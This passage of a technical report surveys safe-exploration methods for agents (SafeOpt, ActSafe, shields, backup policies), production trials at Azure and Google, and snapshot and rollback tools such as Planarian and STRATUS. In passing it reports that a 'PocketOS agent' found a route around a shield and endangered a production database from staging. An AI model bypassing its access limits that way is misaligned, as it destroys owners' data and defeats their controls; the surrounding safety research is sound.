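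Measurement error slows this down. If the reading at 2 GB could be wrong by 0.03, the agent can count on only 0.09 there. That would justify going down only to 1.6 GB, which the agent already knew was safe. SafeOpt and SafeMDP handle such errors with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each untried setting a predicted value and a margin of error. The margin grows with distance from the settings the agent has measured.

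SafeMDP adds two conditions for agents that must move through some states to reach others. The agent must be able to reach the new state from the safe set, and it must be able to return through states it has already judged safe. Among the states that could enlarge the safe set, the agent visits the one it is least sure about. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent eventually explores everything it can reach safely. It never reaches a safe state that lies beyond a band of unsafe ones, because it would have to cross them.

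The agent must know a lot beforehand: a safe place to start, the minimum acceptable value of the safety measure, where each move leads, and how sharply the measure can change. Turchetta and colleagues call the task "hopeless" without a safe start, and say that no one can guarantee safety without prior knowledge if the measure can change abruptly.

The rate of change is the hardest of these to know. If headroom could change by 0.2 per GB, the agent should have stopped at 2.75 GB, and at 1.5 GB the program might be unable to keep up with its customers. But if the agent assumed a very high rate, such as 1.0 per GB, its first step could go no further than 3.75 GB, and small measurement errors might then prevent any more progress.

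SafeOpt's proof uses a bound on the norm of the unknown function, a more technical quantity than *L* that limits how sharply the function can vary overall. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that, in practice, too low a bound easily led to violations and a very cautious one could leave the algorithm stuck. A follow-up, *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), concluded that engineers currently have no way to derive the bound from what they normally know about a system. It argued that nobody can ensure such algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on that bound.

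Its proposed alternative uses a bound on the rate of change, as in the memory example, which engineers can at least interpret. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that this rate is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and instead estimates the norm from data while the agent explores. *PACSBO* (2024) had used a similar approach. With these methods, nobody has to guess the norm, but the agent still gathers its data from settings it already considers safe. Those measurements can't reveal a sudden drop outside those settings, unless one assumes that the function behaves in much the same way everywhere.

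The approach can work well on physical processes, which tend to change gradually. *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026) applied it to a set of water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. Over about 2,000 seconds of learning, no level left that range. Without the safety layer, one level dipped to 44.8%, only 0.2 percentage points below the limit, so the test shows that the method can hold a limit but provides little evidence about whether it can prevent serious accidents.

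### From safe settings to safe policies

A memory limit is one number, but a modern learning agent's policy can have thousands of parameters, which makes it impractical to list every safe policy. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) avoids the list by learning a model of how the system responds to actions. The model includes a margin of error, so many versions of the system remain plausible at any time.

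ActSafe accepts a policy only if the expected cost would stay within the limit under the worst plausible version of the system. Among the policies that pass, it runs the one expected to reach the situations where the model's predictions are most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of plausible versions, which makes the worst case less severe, so more policies pass. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops expanding the set of accepted policies and starts choosing policies for reward.

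As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy ActSafe runs stays within the cost limit. The proof requires at least one safe policy at the start, a system that responds smoothly, random disturbances of a standard form, a known cost function and the same kind of norm bound that SafeOpt needs. It guarantees a near-optimal final policy only after a certain number of episodes, and doubling the episode length multiplies that number by at least 64.

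Computers usually can't find the worst plausible version of the system exactly, so practical programs have relied on approximations that the proofs don't cover. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead draw a finite number of plausible versions and require each policy to stay within a slightly tightened cost limit on all of them. With enough versions, at least one is very probably close to the real system, in which case a policy that is safe on all of them is also safe on the real system. This guarantee can require a large number of versions. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice, but an agent that uses fewer no longer has the guarantee.

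### Shields and backup policies

All the methods so far change how the agent chooses actions. A shield leaves the agent unchanged and checks each action just before it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) points out that a traditional shield needs a complete model of the system to give long-term guarantees. With such a model, a computer can calculate how likely each action in each state is to end in disaster, and forbid actions whose risk exceeds a chosen limit.

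*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied shielding to simulated grids in which an agent could slip into lava. The software calculated the risks once, before training, and then removed forbidden actions from the agent's options at every step. Shielded agents had only a few accidents. An unshielded agent learned to do the task reasonably well but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

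Few real systems come with a complete model, and several shields from 2026 need less. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires knowledge of which states can follow which, but it estimates the probabilities as the agent explores. It may start out strict and loosen as its estimates improve. How a shield treats uncertainty is critical because a single estimate can understate the risk. If an action has gone well ten times out of ten, the best single estimate of its risk is zero, but an action with a 26% risk would also go well ten times in a row about once in twenty attempts. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore keeps a range for each probability and plans for the worst case within it. It also shows that shields built on single estimates can let unsafe behaviour through.

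When a shield blocks an action, a backup policy that performs modestly but is known to be safe can act instead. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy in an algorithm called SOOPER. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the agent took the proposed action and the backup policy then took over. If the total is under the limit, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy acts.

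At the shop, the backup could be to restore the 4 GB limit. Suppose the owners accept up to 20 failed checkouts in a trial, and 8 have already failed when the agent proposes to lower the memory further. If the pessimistic estimate is 9 more failures, the total would be 17 and the agent may proceed. If the estimate is 13, the total would be 21, so the agent restores the old limit instead. The estimate includes failures during the recovery because the agent has to restore the limit while it can still keep the total within 20.

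SOOPER also discourages the agent from relying on the backup. The agent practises in its learned model, where each handover to the backup ends the run with a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup would have earned. The agent therefore does better by finding policies that don't trigger a handover. Without such a deterrent, interventions can harm learning. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) found that training gradually broke down when a safe controller frequently took over, and attributed this to the sudden shifts the takeovers caused in the training data.

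### Violations during learning

The baseline for these methods is an ordinary learner that trains by trial and error. In a simulated driving task, one such learner spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass, which counted as unsafe, according to *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026). The table shows the results of the three algorithms that choose or override whole policies, and what each had before the count began.

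| Algorithm | System | Result during learning | What it had beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActSafe (As and colleagues) | Simulated pendulum and simulated pole on a cart, ten episodes each | No cost | A set of safe policies |
| ActSafe with camera images | Simulated robot navigation | Much lower costs than the alternatives; one violation in a harder version of a task | 200,000 practice steps on which violations did not count |
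| SOOPER (Wendl and colleagues) | Physical remote-controlled race car, five runs | Cost within the limit throughout | A cautious policy from a simulator |
| Sampled models (Vignola and colleagues) | Physical remote-controlled race car, three runs | Cost within the limit throughout | Recorded drives of the real car |

The race-car results are the strongest, because the cars were real and learned while driving past tyres at speed. SOOPER's car ended with about twice the reward of the cautious policy it started from. In the experiment by Vignola and colleagues, cost was the energy the car lost in collisions, so staying within the limit doesn't show that it never touched a tyre. A version that relied on the average prediction, without requiring safety on every sampled model, had higher costs in training. Both experiments were small and report averages over a few runs.

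The last column matters as much as the results because it shows that every agent started with some prior knowledge. In ActSafe's camera tasks, the riskiest period came before violations were counted. Similarly, *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that every policy is safe only after an initial phase, in which the agent may violate the limit while it estimates how the system works. The length of that phase grows with the square of the number of states and the fourth power of the episode length. This could be acceptable for a small simulated robot, but a database has far too many states for such a phase to be practical.

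The guarantees are also probabilistic, and small risks add up here too. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that every policy its method tries keeps a margin of safety, with a chance of failure that grows with the number of iterations. A guarantee also covers only systems that meet its assumptions. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) traced most of its method's remaining violations to badly chosen parameters in the Gaussian process.

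### Applying these methods to the shop

A safe set requires a measure of distance between actions under which nearby actions have similar effects. Memory limits have such a measure, but commands in general don't. "Delete the table orders_old" and "delete the table orders" differ by only four characters, but the first may free some disk space while the second destroys the business's records. Successfully deleting any number of old tables would not show that the next deletion is safe.

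Even a setting whose effects look smooth can change them abruptly at some point. If a program needs more memory than its limit allows, the operating system may kill it. Headroom could therefore fall gradually as the limit drops from 4 GB to 1.8 GB, then reach zero at 1.7 GB. The agent in the earlier example, having measured 0.12 at 2 GB, would consider 1.3 GB safe. An owner who knows about the sudden drop can set a minimum above it, but the shop's safety then depends on the owner's knowledge rather than the agent's measurements.

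A safe starting point can also be hard to find. An agent tuning a healthy program can start from the current settings. But if nobody has run a command on this system before, such as one that changes the structure of the orders table, there is no earlier safe case to start from. And when an agent is called in because checkout is failing, the shop is already outside its limits. A method that may only move from one acceptable state to another therefore can't start when the owners most want it to act.

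A limit on average loss works well for small, repeated losses, such as failed checkouts, but poorly for a loss that can happen only once. Suppose the orders table holds a million orders and the limit is an expected loss of 25 orders per episode. A policy that drops the table in one episode out of 40,000 meets that limit exactly. Lowering the limit makes the disaster rarer, but the agent would have to drop the table to measure how rare it is. Researchers can put a race car back at the starting line after a collision, and both SOOPER and the sampling method assume such resets between episodes. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both list learning without resets as an open problem.

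Someone also has to define the cost before learning starts. If it counts only failed checkouts, an agent can delete the shop's backups without adding to it. Researchers have tried to penalize side effects without listing them, but that requires working out what an action's effects are.

Live systems also change. SafeMDP never removes a state from its safe set, which is reasonable for terrain, but at the shop, a memory limit that left enough headroom in March may fail during the December sales. *Who Improves the Robot?* advises checking cost estimates, margins of error and return paths against current conditions before exploring further. It says exploration on the physical system must pause if no available trial then looks safe.

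Shields carry over to the shop more easily, because a shield can be a simple list of rules. A read-only credential is a very strict shield, and AWS's list of supported operations is a looser one. Neither needs a smooth measure or a table of probabilities, but there is no proof that the actions they allow are harmless. A shield also can't block actions taken through routes it doesn't cover, and the PocketOS agent found such a route.

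The other methods suit a narrower set of jobs, in which the agent starts from a setting that works, adjusts a number in small steps, can quickly measure any harm and can restore the old value. Memory limits away from the cliff fit this description, and so does the number of running copies of the checkout program. Engineers can make some other changes fit it too. Replacing the checkout program with a new version normally happens all at once, but if the shop sends 1% of its customers to the new version, then 2%, then 5%, the agent can raise that percentage gradually.

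## Learning by trial on production infrastructure

Microsoft and Google have let programs experiment on live systems, mostly on narrow jobs of this kind. These trials show how much a program can learn by experimenting, and what its owners must set up beforehand to keep its mistakes tolerable.

### Trying repairs on Azure's servers

Microsoft's Azure cloud runs on physical servers called nodes. Each node hosts several virtual machines, which are simulated computers that customers rent. Narya, the system with the fifteen-month production record, watches for signs that a node is about to fail, such as disk errors, and decides what to do. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes a node with a predicted 70% chance of failing. Nobody acted on the warning, and the node crashed 31 hours later, taking 17 virtual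 machines offline. But acting on every warning also does harm, because about one in five is false and moving a virtual machine can interrupt it.

Azure used to respond to every predicted node failure in the same way. It stopped placing new virtual machines on the node, tried to move the existing ones, waited seven days, moved the rest by force, and sent the node for repair. Because Azure never tried anything else, its engineers couldn't tell whether another plan would have been better.

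Narya instead chooses between doing nothing and four plans that engineers have written:

- Stop placing new virtual machines on the node, move the existing ones elsewhere while they keep running, and send the node for diagnosis.
- Do the same, but put the node back into service after a set time.
- Stop placing new virtual machines on the node, and reload its operating system while preserving the existing ones in memory (a "soft reboot").
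- Place new virtual machines elsewhere where possible, and leave the existing ones alone.

Levy and colleagues decided against letting Narya combine steps freely, because a bad combination could do customers significant harm.

Narya began with randomized comparisons, also known as A/B tests. When a node triggers a particular warning, Narya assigns it one of the plans under test, each with equal probability. It then counts how often the virtual machines on that node are interrupted, including after it moves them to another node. Without random assignment, engineers might give the most drastic plan to the nodes in the worst condition, which would make that plan look worse than it is. If the same node triggers the same warning again, it gets the same plan, so that the effects of two plans don't mix. Once a statistical test shows that one plan causes fewer interruptions, Narya uses it for every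 node with that warning and keeps monitoring the results.

Until a test reaches a result, many nodes keep getting the worse plan. The tests that reached one took between 12 and 140 days, with a median of 29.5. Narya can give fewer nodes the worse plan by using a bandit, an algorithm that shifts towards the better option while it is still learning. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines, where a gambler pays for every pull while finding out which machine is best.

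Suppose plan A has led to 20 interruptions on 10 nodes, and plan B to 12 interruptions on another 10. Narya's bandit models each plan's true interruption rate with a gamma distribution whose shape parameter is 1 + interruptions and whose rate parameter is 1 + nodes. The means of the two distributions are about 1.9 and 1.2 interruptions per node. For each new warning, the bandit draws one possible interruption rate from each distribution and picks the plan with the lower draw. It would pick plan A about 8% of the time. If the same pattern held over 100 nodes per plan, it would almost never pick A.

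A bandit that stops trying a plan can't detect when that plan improves. Narya therefore gives less weight to old results and reserves 5% to 10% of its choices for exploration. For one warning about slow storage, doing nothing seemed slightly better at first, but in late March 2020 moving the virtual machines became better, and these measures helped the bandit switch. Levy and colleagues never found out what had changed.

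In March 2020, Narya's nine experiments reduced interruptions by an estimated 26.2% compared with the old plan. Always choosing the best plan would have reduced them by 35.4%, so the difference is roughly the reduction Narya missed while learning which plan was best. Both figures cover only interruptions from the hardware failures that Narya targets. The comparison can also overstate Narya's benefit, because engineers would have improved the old plan if they had still been using it. Levy and colleagues corrected their figures for one such case in July, when a firmware change set off many false warnings.

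### Are production trials indispensable?

Levy and colleagues call exploration with production workload "indispensable" for finding the best or nearly best plan. They argue that a plan's effect depends on the network, the hardware, the size of the virtual machines and what customers are doing with them. Nobody can model all of this in advance, and it keeps changing, so engineers have to try the plans to see which works best.

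Some results contradicted what engineers expected. After one disk warning, 85% of nodes failed within a week, so moving virtual machines away early should have helped a lot, but few could be moved in time. The plan eventually reduced interruptions from that failure by about 28%, largely because it kept new virtual machines off bad nodes.

Soft reboots had gone well in a few offline tests, but when Narya tried them on 51 nodes after the same warning, none succeeded because the nodes failed preliminary checks. This result is weaker support for learning by trial in production, because running only those checks would probably have revealed the problem.

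The argument is convincing for choosing among acceptable plans when the difference between them is an average over thousands of varied machines. It doesn't justify trying an action that might be catastrophic. Narya's engineers had ruled out such actions before Narya started. They also forbade certain plans for certain failures, limited how many nodes Narya could take out of use at once, and monitored customer complaints for harm not reflected in the interruption count.

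Azure still learns by trial in its Failure Prediction & Detection system, which builds on Narya and began operating in 2024. Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues explain in *Azure's shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* that the system adds contextual bandits, which take features of each case into account and can learn, for example, that a plan suits one generation of hardware but not another. They report over 36% fewer reboots but don't give the baseline. When the system can't move a virtual machine without interrupting it, Azure asks the customer to redeploy the machine before a deadline.

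### Learning on the server itself

Narya can wait weeks for its results, but some other programs on a node have to decide within a second or less. These programs need to learn on the node itself, and engineers can't check each new version of the model before it affects customers. *SOL* (Wang, Crankshaw and colleagues, 2022) is a framework designed to keep such programs safe.

One program learns when to run a processor faster. Every second it chooses between 1.5, 1.9 and 2.3 GHz. In 90% of cases it picks the speed it has learned is best, and otherwise it picks one at random. This ε-greedy rule would eventually choose a fatal action if one were available, but here a bad choice mostly wastes a second's worth of power.

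SOL splits each program into a model, which makes predictions, and an actuator, which acts on them. The two run separately, so the actuator can still return the processor to its normal speed of 1.5 GHz if the model gets stuck. Wang and colleagues deliberately caused three kinds of failure in the processor program, with these results:

| Failure | Check and fallback | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
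|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings are invalid | Discard readings outside the possible range; use normal speed if too few are left | 17% lower performance | No loss |
| The model always picks the highest speed | Compare recent rewards with those expected at normal speed; ignore the model while it does worse | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Predictions arrive 30 seconds late | Give each prediction an expiry time; return to normal speed after 5 seconds without a fresh one | 36% more power | 3% more power |

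The actuator also monitors the effect on the node directly, in case something else goes wrong. Every program must come with an idempotent clean-up function that engineers can run at any time, even after a crash, to stop the program and restore the node's normal settings.

The safeguards reduce harm but don't eliminate it. Another program moves rarely used data to slower memory, and should keep at least 80% of memory accesses in fast memory. It met that target 66% of the time without safeguards and 90% with them on a workload designed to confuse it. All these tests ran on a single server, and Wang and colleagues chose the failures and built the checks to catch them, so the tests provide little evidence about failures nobody has thought of.

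### Cooling data centres

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that controlled the fans and water valves cooling a server floor in a large data centre. The program started with almost no information about how these affected temperature and air pressure. For three hours, it changed each fan and valve setting by small random amounts every 30 seconds. The researchers limited the size of each change and kept the settings within a range based on past operation. The program then fitted a simple linear model to the results and used it to choose settings.

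Lazic and colleagues trained two other models to test whether the random changes were worth making, and let each of the three models control the floor for about a day. The table compares costs only for times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Average cost of control |
|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 110.2 |
| One week of logs from the existing controllers | 117.9 |
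| Three hours of always choosing what currently looked best | 140.4 |

The logs contained 56 times as much data, but the existing controllers had kept conditions too steady for the logs to show what other settings would do. The third model had as much data as the first, so the deliberate exploration probably explains the difference. Lazic and colleagues estimated that their method could cut the floor's cooling costs by about 9%. However, they compared one day of their method with one week of the existing controllers, which were cheaper when the servers were lightly loaded and the incoming water was cool.

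That same year, DeepMind and Google announced that an AI system was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the system's improvement in energy efficiency grew from 12% to around 30% over nine months. The system discarded actions it was unsure about, and a local controller checked the rest against its own limits. Operators could switch back to the old rules at any time. They also kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The 30% figure comes from a comparison with past performance, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

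*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the cooling system in Google's data centres as confirmed reinforcement learning. But Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, say their algorithm is similar to the one used there. They tested it on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use building that included a clinic. Every five minutes, the program predicted the energy use and future sensor readings for 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, and rejected those likely to break a limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, but sometimes chose one whose effect was uncertain, in order to learn.

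The program and the existing controller ran on alternate days for three months. The program used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It could guarantee that it would stay within the 59 limits on its settings, but could only predict whether it would stay within the 24 limits on sensor readings. It sometimes broke the sensor limits, about as often as the existing controller did. The limits were difficult to write down because facility managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but couldn't list every unacceptable one in advance.

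Exploring on live equipment is useful for learning to control cooling, but more recent projects have managed without it. Meta trained its program in a simulator because learning online risked unsafe temperatures and breaches of service requirements (*Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization*, 2024). Zhan and colleagues trained theirs on existing records (*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). In 2,000 hours of tests in a production data centre, their program saved 14% to 21% of cooling energy without violating any constraint.

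### Adding and dropping database indexes

Microsoft also lets a program change the indexes in customers' databases. An index speeds up searches, but the database has to update it whenever the data changes, so a badly chosen index can slow the database down. Databases can estimate an index's effect beforehand, but the estimates are sometimes wrong.

Azure SQL Database therefore creates an index, measures performance and removes the index if performance doesn't improve. It also drops duplicate indexes and those unused for 93 days, according to SQLServerCentral's *Azure SQL Database*. Das, Grbic and colleagues, who work on the service, report in *Automatically Indexing Millions of Databases in Microsoft Azure SQL Database* (2019) that it improved the performance of hundreds of thousands of databases. Customers' databases can run slower until the service reverses a bad choice. In a case described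 by Virtual-DBA, a database consultancy, an automatically created index caused a 108% regression in performance before the system removed it.

### What made the trials tolerable

| Program | Possible actions | Exposed to one trial | Compared with | When harm shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narya | Four plans or nothing | One node | Other nodes | Reliable count after 10 to 30 days |
| SOL's processor program | Three speeds | One virtual machine | The same machine at other speeds | Within seconds |
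| Cooling, Lazic and colleagues | Fan and valve settings | One server floor | Other days | Readings every 30 seconds |
| Cooling, Luo and colleagues | Temperature and flow settings, on–off switches | One site's cooling plant | Alternate days | Readings every five minutes |
| Azure SQL Database | Adding or dropping an index | One database | The same database before the change | Soon after the change |

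Each program had only a few kinds of action, nearly all of which operators already used. The cooling programs could combine their settings in a vast number of ways, but every setting stayed within limits that engineers had chosen. This resembles the safe-set methods, except that the limits came mainly from operating experience rather than a proof.

Each trial also put little at risk. A Narya trial affected one node out of a very large number. Lazic and colleagues exposed a whole server floor, so they kept their changes small. Having many similar machines also helps with comparison, because different machines can get different treatments. The cooling and database programs each had only one system to learn from, but their results could be compared across periods because the old settings were easy to restore.

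Harm usually showed up quickly in something the program already measured. Narya is a partial exception because, although an interruption is visible at once, measuring a plan's effect on a node takes 10 to 30 days. Azure can tolerate that delay because each decision affects few customers.

A language-model agent with a command line starts without most of these advantages. It can respond to each problem with a command that no operator has ever run on that system, and a single command can put the whole production database at risk, as happened at PocketOS. The online shop may run ten similar copies of its checkout program, but it has only one orders table. Operators can notice a slower checkout within minutes, but they may not notice a deleted backup until somebody needs it.

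The owners can restore some of these conditions by replacing the agent's command line with a few fixed tools. An agent that can only restart or add one copy of the checkout program at a time works under much the same conditions as Narya.

But they can't easily supply enough repetition. Suppose one repair fails 10% of the time and another 5%. A standard randomized test needs more than 400 trials of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Narya's mitigation engine handles hundreds to thousands of requests a day, but a shop with one such incident a week would need about 16 years to finish the test. For problems that rarely repeat, an agent must learn mostly by investigating the case in front of it. Azure's engineers also use AI for this kind of work. Su, Dua and colleagues describe using it to find out why particular virtual machines took too long to recover, which engineers used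 to do by searching logs by hand.

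## The case for working on copies and making changes undoable

A shop whose checkout fails once a week can't let an agent run hundreds of trials on the live system, but it can give the agent a copy to break as often as needed. If the agent has to work on the live system, the owners can make sure it can undo its changes. Either way, the agent may try actions whose effects nobody knows yet, including some that Narya's engineers would have ruled out. The owners then rely less on the agent's judgement and more on the copy, which may differ from the original, or on the undo, which may not restore everything.

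### Dry runs, staging systems and simulators

The easiest substitute for a trial is a dry run, a preview that reports what a command would change without changing it. Kubernetes, a widely used program for managing clusters, offers dry runs for many of its commands, processing the request and returning the result without saving anything. The agent in *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) does a dry run where it can, then executes the command, adjusts it or drops it.

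A dry run catches a misspelt setting or a request that Kubernetes would refuse, but it doesn't run the program under the new setting. If the agent previews a 2 GB memory limit for the checkout program, the preview will succeed even if the program needs more memory.

A staging system runs the program, so the agent can lower the limit there, send artificial orders and see what happens. A simulator, like the one Meta used to train its cooling program, only imitates the real system, so it contains only the behaviour its builders knew about.

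A fork is a copy of a running system at one moment, including what its programs hold in memory. If a payment program's memory is slowly filling up, a freshly started copy in staging will look healthy for hours, but a fork will have the fault from the start.

### Saving and restoring an agent's surroundings

*PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can save everything an agent has been working on and return to it later. "Snapshot" saves the current state, "rollback" returns to a saved state, and "fork" starts a separate branch from one. The agent, its user or the host can use these operations.

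The agent's local tools run in a container, which gives programs their own files and isolates them from the rest of the machine. To take a snapshot, Planarian waits for current tool calls to finish and holds back new ones. It freezes the programs in the container and saves whatever has changed in their memory since the last snapshot. It also marks the current version of the files, which takes almost no time because the file system keeps old versions instead of overwriting them. It then records the agent's place in the log of its calls to outside services and lets the programs continue.

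Most outside services can't save and restore their own state on request. Planarian therefore sends the agent's calls through a go-between that prepares a compensating action for each change. So far, Guo, Chen and colleagues have built the go-between only for SQL, the standard language for database commands.

Suppose the agent tells the shop's database to delete all abandoned orders. The go-between wraps this command in a transaction, a group of commands that the database carries out either completely or not at all. The transaction copies the rows to be deleted, deletes them, and then logs which rows the command affected. On rollback, the go-between restores deleted rows and removes any that the agent added, undoing the logged changes in reverse order. It rejects any request that it can't prepare to undo.

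After a rollback, Planarian keeps the agent's context and adds a note describing the restored state and the results of earlier attempts from that point. Without the note, the agent might assume that its changes still existed. If Planarian erased the context too, the agent might repeat the same mistake.

To measure how much snapshots slow agents down, Guo, Chen and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs and took a snapshot after each tool call or database request. The table shows how much longer the tasks took than without snapshots.

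| Tasks | Extra time with Planarian | Extra time with a full copy at every snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 9 system-administration tasks | 1% | 20% |
| 16 software build and configuration tasks | Under 3% | 59% |
| 50 database tasks, including undo in the database | 3% | Not measured |

Planarian adds little delay, mainly because it takes most snapshots while the language model is generating its next action. But when an agent sends several requests in a row, it has to wait for each snapshot.

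Rollback can also make an agent more successful. With Planarian, an agent that could return to an earlier point after dying in Mario scored 15 times as much in 100 steps as an agent without Planarian. In Flappy Bird and a simplified Minecraft, it scored 1.4 times as much. An agent that took snapshots but couldn't return to them also beat the agent without Planarian, so some of the gain didn't come from rollback. Taking snapshots may have changed the timing of the games.

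A game has no other users, and Planarian guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the part of the outside service that the agent works with. The shop's orders table doesn't meet this condition, because customers use it constantly. If the agent changes an order's status and the customer then corrects the address, restoring the old row would erase the correction. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same kind of loss when they restored whole files.

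### Forking a program without copying its memory

Copying a program that holds many gigabytes in memory can take minutes. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at NVIDIA that avoids most of that work. It forks a whole running container, including its programs, memory, files and internal network connections.

At first, all branches share the same memory. When a branch changes something, the system gives it its own copy of the 4-kilobyte page containing that data, so each branch needs extra memory only for what it changes. The system treats files in a similar way. If the agent keeps an untouched branch as a restore point, the system can pause that branch, or move its private pages to disk to free memory.

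Guo, Zhang and colleagues tested forking, which copies a running program, on chip-design programs that are slow to start and load very large files. The usual way to duplicate a session is to save it to disk, start the program again and load the saved session. For one chip design, this took 86.5 seconds, while forking took 1.03 seconds. For a larger design, forking cut the time from 185.7 seconds to 3.0 seconds.

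The memory savings shrink as the branches diverge. Six branches of the larger design used 72% less memory than six separate copies immediately after the fork, but only 34% less once each branch had done some work.

How much time forks save on a whole task depends on what else takes time. Without forks, one task required restarting a layout program to check each proposed repair. Ten rounds of checks on the largest design took 23.7 hours with restarts and 2.5 hours with forks. For small designs, forks cut the time by about half. All these tests replayed fixed sequences of tool calls without a language model, so the times exclude how long a model takes to choose its actions.

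An agent could use such forks to try a different index on each branch of the shop's database and keep the index that helps most. Guo, Zhang and colleagues suggest databases as a use but didn't test one. The database would also have to be running inside TimeTravelContainer already, because the system sits between programs and the machine's own operating system.

### What a copy leaves out

Even a perfect fork immediately starts to differ from the original, because customers go on using the original. The copy receives no orders unless somebody sends it artificial ones. The owners can replay recorded customer requests on it, but customers also react to what they see. If checkout slows down, some will press "pay" again, and a recording made on a fast day doesn't include those extra requests. Levy and colleagues gave a similar reason for trying repair plans on Azure's real servers.

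Copying a system also doesn't copy the outside services it depends on. A copy of the checkout program still needs a payment service. If it connects to the real one, a test order may charge a real card. If it uses a stand-in, the stand-in behaves as its programmer expected, and the cause of the slow checkout may be something the programmer didn't expect. Planarian can't fork most outside services either. Two branches that changed the same remote database would interfere with each other, so Planarian cuts a forked container off from any service that offers only compensation. Databases such as Neon and Dolt can create branches of their own data, and a fork could include those branches.

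Copying too much is also dangerous. Configuration files contain passwords and tokens, so a faithful copy of the shop contains credentials that work on the real one. An agent allowed to break the copy could then break the original by mistake, as the PocketOS agent did from staging. The owners should replace the credentials in the copy and close its network routes to production. Each change makes the copy less like the original, and the agent can't test the parts they replaced or closed.

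Copies are most useful for questions that don't depend on the parts of the live system they lack. An agent can use a copy to test whether the database can build a new index without errors and whether a known query then runs faster, but not to predict reliably whether checkout will keep working during the December sales. Once the agent has found a promising repair, it still has to make that repair on the live system.

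### STRATUS: changing a live system with a way back

Chen and colleagues designed STRATUS to repair failures in cloud systems without human help. It divides the work among four agents:

- The detection agent watches the system and reports failures.
- The diagnosis agent looks for the faulty part and the cause.
- The mitigation agent plans a repair and carries it out.
- The undo agent reverses a repair that has made things worse.

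The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. A fixed program determines which agent runs next, so the language models don't control the handovers. The undo agent needs little intelligence because it only works backwards through a list of recorded changes.

To decide whether a repair has made things worse, STRATUS needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity μ of a state *s* as

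μ(*s*) = *w*₁|*A*| + *w*₂|*V*| + *w*₃|*L*|

Here |*A*| is the number of active alerts, |*V*| is the number of broken service-level agreements (promises to customers about speed or availability), and |*L*| is the number of unhealthy servers. The positive weights *w* set how much each kind of problem counts. For example, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, five alerts, two broken agreements and one unhealthy server give a severity of 5 + 4 + 3 = 12. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

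The mitigation agent makes its changes in transactions. It records the state *s*_pre, runs its commands one after another, and then looks at the resulting state *s*_post. If the system is still up and

μ(*s*_post) ≤ μ(*s*_pre)

the agent commits, which means that it keeps the changes. Otherwise, the undo agent restores *s*_pre.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the rule with hypothetical repairs. In one, a server has a problem and severity is 12. The agent stops Kubernetes from placing new programs on the server, evicts the programs already there, and adjusts how many copies are running. Severity rises to 18 during the move and then falls to 9, which is below the initial 12, so the agent commits. In another, severity is 15, and the agent tries to install a new version of a program. It stops every copy, switches to the new version, and starts three copies. The new version is faulty, and severity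 rises to 24 and then 30, so the undo agent restores the old version and severity returns to 15.

The rule leads to a guarantee that Chen and colleagues call Transactional No-Regression. If severity is 12 when STRATUS detects the failure, for example, it will never be above 12 between transactions. The proof is that reading changes nothing, a committed transaction can't have raised severity, and an aborted one leaves the system in the state it was in before the transaction.

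### The three assumptions

The guarantee requires that only one agent make changes at a time, that the undo restore the earlier state exactly, and that each transaction stay below a maximum length, which Chen and colleagues set at 20 commands.

STRATUS enforces the first of these with a lock, which an agent must hold to change anything. But the lock applies only to the agents in STRATUS. If an engineer working on the same failure changes a setting that an agent has just changed, the undo agent could reverse the engineer's change as well.

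Exact undo is the hardest assumption to meet. Kubernetes makes undoing changes easier because it keeps a description of how each part of the system should be set up and constantly adjusts the system to match. STRATUS saves the old description before each change. To undo a transaction, it restores the saved descriptions, starting with the most recent. It rejects commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace, a group that may contain a whole application. It can also make some of these commands reversible. For example, when the agent asks to delete a file, STRATUS can move it to a backup volume instead.

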